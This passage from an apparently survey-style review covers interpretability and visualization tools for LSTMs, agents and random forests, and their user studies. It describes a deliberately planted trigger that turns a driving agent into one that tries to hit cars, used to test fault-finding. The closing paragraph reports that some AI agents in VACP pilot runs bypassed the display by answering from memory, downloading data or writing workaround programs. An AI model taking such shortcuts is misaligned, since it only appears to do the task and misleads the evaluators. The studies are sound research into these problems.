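| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The difference is small for boxes, given the uncertainty of two or three points on each figure, but large for the agent's own movement. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the path, so it can predict a move well and still be a poor tool for changing it. The rate for agent-movement channels is only 53.2%, partly because the agent doesn't use them when it is pushing a box.

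The researchers also traced how the network builds a path. Certain connections extend an active path to the next square, and walls create negative values that travel back along the path and cancel it. When the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive in one level, the network kept the blocked path and planned straight through the wall. Strengthening the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4 allowed the agent, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level. These experiments identified what makes the agent back out of dead ends, while a display of the arrows could only have suggested that it does.

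Twenty-one of the 96 channels remain unlabeled, and the 10.5% loss shows that channels outside the path group also matter. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, so a channel can be read like a map. This is an unusual advantage, since the LSTM units in a language model have no such layout. Taufeeque and colleagues did find the same mechanisms in four other training runs.

### Why a forest is different

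Each tree in a random forest computes its vote entirely by following a decision path from root to leaf, so no experiment is needed to show that the forest uses these paths. Removing a tree also doesn't change how the others vote. If 55 of 100 trees vote for a loan and 45 vote against it, removing ten of the 55 simply leaves a tie. In an LSTM, by contrast, disabling ten units changes the inputs of all the others at the next step.

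Summaries of a random forest's decision paths, such as iForest's feature summary or RuleExplorer's selection of 80 rules, may be inaccurate. Errors in a summary's predictions are easy to measure by comparing them with the full forest's predictions. Projections of paths or rules can distort distances, as projections of hidden states can, and the same checks apply.

Even an exact path can mislead a reader about what the vote depends on. Suppose a tree first tests whether A ≤ 0.5. Inputs that fail go to a second test, C ≤ 0.5, and the tree predicts c2 whether they pass or fail it. The path of an input with A = 0.8 and C = 0.3 includes a condition on C, but changing C alone cannot change the vote. The user can find this out by changing C and running the tree again.

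## User studies and use in practice

Researchers can test a claim about the model by disabling a unit or rerunning a projection, but they can learn whether people draw correct conclusions from a display only by watching people use it. Such studies can measure whether users can read the display, whether they like it, whether they form a correct belief about the model, and whether they improve the model.

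A user can read a display correctly, draw the wrong conclusion from it and still rate the tool highly. For example, a user of the Racetrack glyphs may correctly see that two spikes have almost the same length and conclude that the agent hasn't learned which way to steer. That conclusion may be wrong, because both moves may be equally good.

### Evaluations without a comparison group

The developers of six systems described in earlier sections collected these results:

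| System | Participants | Procedure | Main result | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iForest | 10 people from a university and an industry research lab | 10 timed tasks, then 12 interview questions | Completion times of up to about 30 seconds | Reading, opinions |
| Tree clusters (Sondag and colleagues) | 2 domain experts | 6 tasks while thinking aloud, then 2 questionnaires | Good answers to 3 tasks, above-average usability scores | Reading, liking, some beliefs |
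| RuleExplorer | 6 experts in banking, investment and machine learning | Case studies with 3 of them, interviews with all 6 | Accuracy rose by about 5 and 3 percentage points | Liking, model improvement |
| Racetrack glyphs | 20 people with knowledge of action policies and neural networks | Questions about policies, then 12 ratings | 84% correct on single policies | Reading, liking, some beliefs |
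| DRLViz | 3 researchers who build reinforcement learning models | Demonstration, free exploration, questionnaire and discussion | Positive feedback and several interpretations | Liking |
| LSTMVis | Website visitors and people who tried the software | Usage statistics and comments after release | About 19,500 page views in 300 days | Interest, use |

None of the developers describes a comparison group that did the same tasks with another tool, so the results can't show whether a simpler display would have worked as well.

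Zhao and colleagues chart how long participants in the iForest study took to answer, but not how many answers were right. The tasks covered what the researchers considered all the important aspects of interpreting a random forest. Participants answered within half a minute, which suggests that they could find information on the screen quickly. Working out why a forest misclassified a particular passenger would probably take longer.

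In the study by Sondag and colleagues, two experts practised on a data set of penguins and then examined a forest that classified glass samples. They had little difficulty naming the most important features, judging the forest's overall performance and finding the class it misclassified most. They were less sure how the forest recognized headlamp glass and why it misclassified building glass. They found several factors for each, but didn't know whether they had enough information. One of them also couldn't judge how well the clusters represented the forest. The experts had more trouble explaining the forest's decisions, which the system was built to help them do, than finding totals that a simple table could provide.

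Both experts relied on the view of individual decision trees to check their findings. They found this view more familiar than the new plots. They rated the system at 70 and 82.5 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with a maximum score of 100 and an average of 68. On a second questionnaire, designed for visualizations, they rated it at 6.02 and 5.65 out of 7. With only two participants, these scores are weak evidence of how other users would rate the system.

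The Racetrack study had more participants and more questions with definite answers. Groß and colleagues first asked users to find regions where a single policy was weak or dangerous. Users chose the correct options 84% of the time, but it is unclear how far this exceeds guessing without the number of options per question. Users then looked for regions where further training had made a policy worse. They identified 80% of these regions correctly from a list of candidates, and 95% of their answers were correct when they searched for regions themselves.

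In another task, users had to choose the best of nine discount factors. About 43% of the answers were 0.95 and 38% were 0.99, both of which Groß and colleagues considered good choices. Random guessing would have produced one of these two values 22% of the time. This is some evidence that users formed correct beliefs about the policies as well as reading the glyphs. Other questions, such as those about where a policy was "undecided", may test only whether users found similar Q-values.

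After one to two hours with the tool, users had the most difficulty with stacks of glyphs. Most users (55%) preferred the Chosen Action glyph, while 30%, mostly the more experienced ones, preferred the Q-Glyph. The Chosen Action glyph does not show how close the other actions came to being chosen, so users' preferences are a poor guide to how much information a display provides.

In the DRLViz study, three experts saw a 10-minute demonstration and then used the tool to explore an agent that collects four items in a fixed order. They formed the beliefs described earlier, including that the agent's memory did not contain a dead end, but nobody tested these beliefs during the study. One expert had designed both the agent and its task and was the main collaborator on DRLViz, so he was not a typical user. All three considered the t-SNE projection the most useful view, although it is also the most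 likely to show misleading groups. They disliked the control for zooming in on a few memory units, because they lost sight of the units they wanted to follow.

Only the RuleExplorer study measured whether users could improve a model. The three experts in its case studies had also helped set the design goals, so the tool suited their way of working. Three further experts needed 5 to 15 minutes to learn the interactions and carry out an analysis. They liked that the tool resembled an ordinary data table and asked for a way to see how changing a rule's conditions would affect the output.

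The gains in accuracy show that experts can find real faults while using RuleExplorer, but not how many they would have found without it. A simple search for impossible combinations of age and work experience, for instance, would also have found the 18-year-old applicant with ten years of experience. The RuleExplorer paper lists a user study comparing the tool with earlier rule displays as future work. Experts also said the tool increased their trust in the model, which is a benefit only if the model is reliable.

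Sondag and colleagues note that researchers have tested random forest visualizations on such different tasks and data sets that an in-depth comparison is currently impossible.

### Searching an agent's behaviour with ASQ-IT

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) compared ASQ-IT, an interactive tool, with a static one on a task with a known answer. ASQ-IT searches recordings of an agent for clips that match a description. DQNViz supports a similar search with regular expressions, but ASQ-IT's users choose from drop-down menus to specify how a clip should start and end, and can add a condition on what happens in between.

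The program translates these choices into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Suppose a user wants clips that start with description $s$, end with description $e$, and begin with a condition $c$ that stops holding along the way. The formula is

$$(s \wedge c) \wedge F\,\neg c \wedge FG\,e,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", $F$ means "at some point" and $G$ means "from then on". In a clip of finite length, $FG\,e$ simply requires $e$ to hold in the last frame.

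For a driving agent, $s$ could be "in lane 1", $c$ "behind another car" and $e$ "in lane 4". A clip matches if the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, is at some point no longer behind one, and finishes in lane 4.

The program turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the recording one frame at a time. It runs forward until it finds the end of a matching clip, then backward to find the start. In a test with ten queries, this search took about 0.2 seconds on average. ASQ-IT covers only recorded behaviour, so it cannot show what the agent would do in a situation the agent never met.

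In the first study, Amitai and colleagues tested whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. They recruited 40 participants online, trained them for about 10 minutes, and gave them six multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions involved matching queries to videos or written descriptions. After excluding two participants who finished unusually fast, they found that participants did significantly better on every question than the 25% expected from guessing. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly.

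Two misunderstandings caused about 90% of the errors. Some participants confused "behind" with "in front of", and some ignored the condition on the middle of the clip. Participants generally rated the system as effective, but their ratings of its efficiency were neutral or slightly negative. The study measured how well participants read the visualizations and how much they liked the system, but not whether they learned anything true about the agent.

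### Finding a planted fault

In the second study, Amitai and colleagues built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. From then on, it followed a different policy and tried to hit other cars. Participants had to identify what triggered the change. The researchers had planted the fault, so they knew the right answer, which is seldom possible when users explore an ordinary trained network.

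The thirteen participants were graduate students who had completed a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, and the other five used HIGHLIGHTS, which selects varied clips of important moments but does not let users search. HIGHLIGHTS gave them 40 videos in a fixed order.

Participants practised on an agent with a different fault and had to pick the fault's trigger from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users found it by querying the options one at a time. HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for the options to appear in the videos and mostly chose the one they had seen most often.

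For the main task, all participants first watched two videos of the faulty agent and suggested possible triggers. They then tested these ideas with their tool and gave a final answer. An unrelated answer scored 0, a partly correct answer scored 1, and the exact trigger scored 3. In the first round, participants could also score 2 by including the exact trigger among several suggestions.

| Measure | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
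|---|---|---|
| Average score before using the tool | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| People with the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of videos watched while testing ideas | 30 | 47.2 |

Queries helped one ASQ-IT user test ideas about what made the agent lose control. The user suspected that the trigger was being above another car, either in lane 2 only or in any lane. Clips of the agent above a car in lane 2 showed it losing control. The user then searched for cases in other lanes and for cases in lane 2 without a car below, and rejected both alternatives. HIGHLIGHTS users could not search for such counterexamples. One said that even 100 videos of the same behaviour would not help, because the task was to refute an idea.

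Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users replaced the exact trigger with a more general, partly correct answer. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users improved their scores, and none scored lower.

Amitai and colleagues see a clear advantage for ASQ-IT, but the sample is too small to establish one. If the same five people would have found the exact trigger with either tool, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the ASQ-IT group about 32% of the time. The ASQ-IT group also started with lower scores, so it had more room to improve and less room to fall than the HIGHLIGHTS group.

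The planted fault also suited ASQ-IT, because the tool's menus included both parts of the trigger (the lane and the position relative to another car). Participants in the first study had asked for queries about speed and distance, which the menus did not offer. A fault that depended on either would have been much harder to find with ASQ-IT. Another weakness is that the paper's first author conducted every interview and knew which tool each participant was using.

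Even so, the design can show whether a tool helps people form correct beliefs about a model, which the six earlier evaluations cannot. Researchers can check users' beliefs against the answer key, however confident the users are, and compare the results with those of the second group, which uses a simpler tool. They could plant faults in other models in the same way, for example by training a forest on data with a deliberately false association and asking users of iForest or RuleExplorer to find it.

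### Explanations that disagree

Users outside a research project may have no correct answers to check a tool against and little reason to doubt what it shows them. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) describes work with the Dutch insurer Achmea, whose fraud team investigates suspicious sick-leave insurance policies. Achmea had trained a model on about 40,000 policies, of which only 129 were labelled as fraud. The model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each and had an error of 27.7%. The fraud experts received only a score for each policy and had to investigate the policy by hand.

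Collaris and colleagues built two dashboards to explain the scores. One listed each feature's contribution, calculated along the decision paths as in Forest Floor, and plotted how the score would change if one feature changed. The other showed simplified rules for the case, with a measure of how faithfully they reproduced the model.

Five fraud experts responded very positively to the dashboards, which they expected to speed up their work. They preferred the rules, which they found clear and concise. They found the plots of single features less useful because most of the curves were nearly flat.

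The three methods identified different features as important. The features with the largest contributions were not those with the greatest effect in the plots, and the most important rules used a third set. This can happen even when all the calculations are correct. Suppose a forest predicts fraud if at least two of three warning signs are present, and a policy has all three. Removing any one sign leaves the prediction unchanged, so all three curves are flat. The signs still have positive contributions, because meeting them along the decision paths raised the predicted probability of fraud.

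Neither the fraud experts nor the insurer's data science teams questioned the explanations, even when the researchers tried to provoke doubts. The experts also mistook the explanations for causes of fraud, although the model had learned only correlations. Collaris and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand something.

This result weakens the evidence from favourable ratings in other studies. If experts readily accept explanations that point to different features, their approval cannot show that a particular explanation is right or that they have understood it. The result does not show that the experts made worse decisions, because Collaris and colleagues do not report the team's speed or accuracy with and without the dashboards.

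Achmea's records used values such as 9999 to fill gaps, which caused further misunderstandings because some rules separated these values from real ones. One condition for fraud was a sickness lasting less than 50 years, which every real case meets. This condition only shows that someone had entered a duration, but an expert could easily read it as a statement about the length of the illness.

Data scientists can make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using tools that explain models and surveyed 197. They found that participants misused the tools and trusted them too much, and few could accurately describe what the visualizations showed. Technical training therefore does not guarantee even the first of the four outcomes, reading the display correctly.

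### LSTMVis after its release

LSTMVis's developers released it in June 2016 with a website, a video, an online demonstration and public source code. The website received about 5,600 visitors in its first week. Over 300 days, only about 10% of users tried the demonstration, and most of them used the examples from the video. By then, about 400 programmers had starred the project on GitHub, and more than 95 had forked it.

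These numbers measure interest, but the developers also report that other researchers applied LSTMVis to a model of business processes and to a study of vague language in privacy policies. A researcher who worked on DNA sequences noticed that one layer of his network used very few of its units and that another had faults caused by a poorly aligned layer. He used these observations to plan later experiments. The developers added features for him, including zooming and multiple rows of annotations. They do not report whether his network became more accurate.

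DRLViz's developers have also published their source code, along with a limited interactive prototype. Others can run and adapt a tool whose code is public, but the code may not be maintained. The latest version of forestFloor listed for R, for example, dates from 2017. LSTMVis's server depends on Python libraries that have changed since 2016, so a new user may need to update the code or install old versions of the libraries.

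### AI agents as users

In 2026, researchers began to adapt visual analytics systems for AI agents. An agent that operates a website normally works from screenshots and the page's underlying code. For a chart with thousands of points, the screenshot does not give exact values, and the code may contain only an image. In *VACP*, Stähle, Gyarmati and colleagues (2026) propose the Visual Analytics Context Protocol, which gives an agent the current state of the display, a list of possible interactions and direct commands for carrying them out. For example, the agent can set the year with a command instead of dragging a slider.

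Stähle and colleagues tested the protocol on five dashboards, which displayed global development, weather, Olympic athletes, flights and cars. Each dashboard had three tasks: locating, identifying and comparing data. Four AI models attempted every task three times under several conditions:

| Information and controls available to the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Screenshots and page code | 28–73%, depending on the model |
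| The same, with the display's state added to the page code | 31–71%, depending on the model |
| Simpler tools written for each dashboard, without screenshots | 89% |
| VACP without screenshots | 97% |

Adding screenshots to VACP took more time and computation without a proportional gain in success for the models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may perform better with screenshots alone.

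Seven people, six of them experts, completed 85.71% of the same 15 tasks. This figure can't be compared fairly with the agents' 97%, because Stähle and colleagues used the participants' feedback to remove ambiguities from the tasks before testing the agents. The agents could also query the data directly, while people had to read values from the charts. When the researchers removed the agents' tool for inspecting data, the agents' success rate fell, particularly on tasks that required exact values.

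The experiment measured whether agents could operate a dashboard and retrieve the right information. It did not include iForest, LSTMVis, DQNViz or any other tool for inspecting a trained model, and no task required an agent to understand how a model works.

Adding the protocol to these tools could also take more effort than it did for most of the dashboards, since LSTMVis and DRLViz are custom-built. The one custom-built dashboard needed 395 lines of code, while the four that used standard chart languages needed about 40.

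A test of agents on model inspection would also need unfamiliar data. In pilot runs by Stähle and colleagues, some agents answered from memory of well-known data sets, downloaded the data from elsewhere or wrote programs to avoid using the display. The researchers then made the instructions stricter and restricted network access. An agent examining iForest's Titanic example might similarly answer from memory which passengers tended to survive, without using the forest's decision paths.
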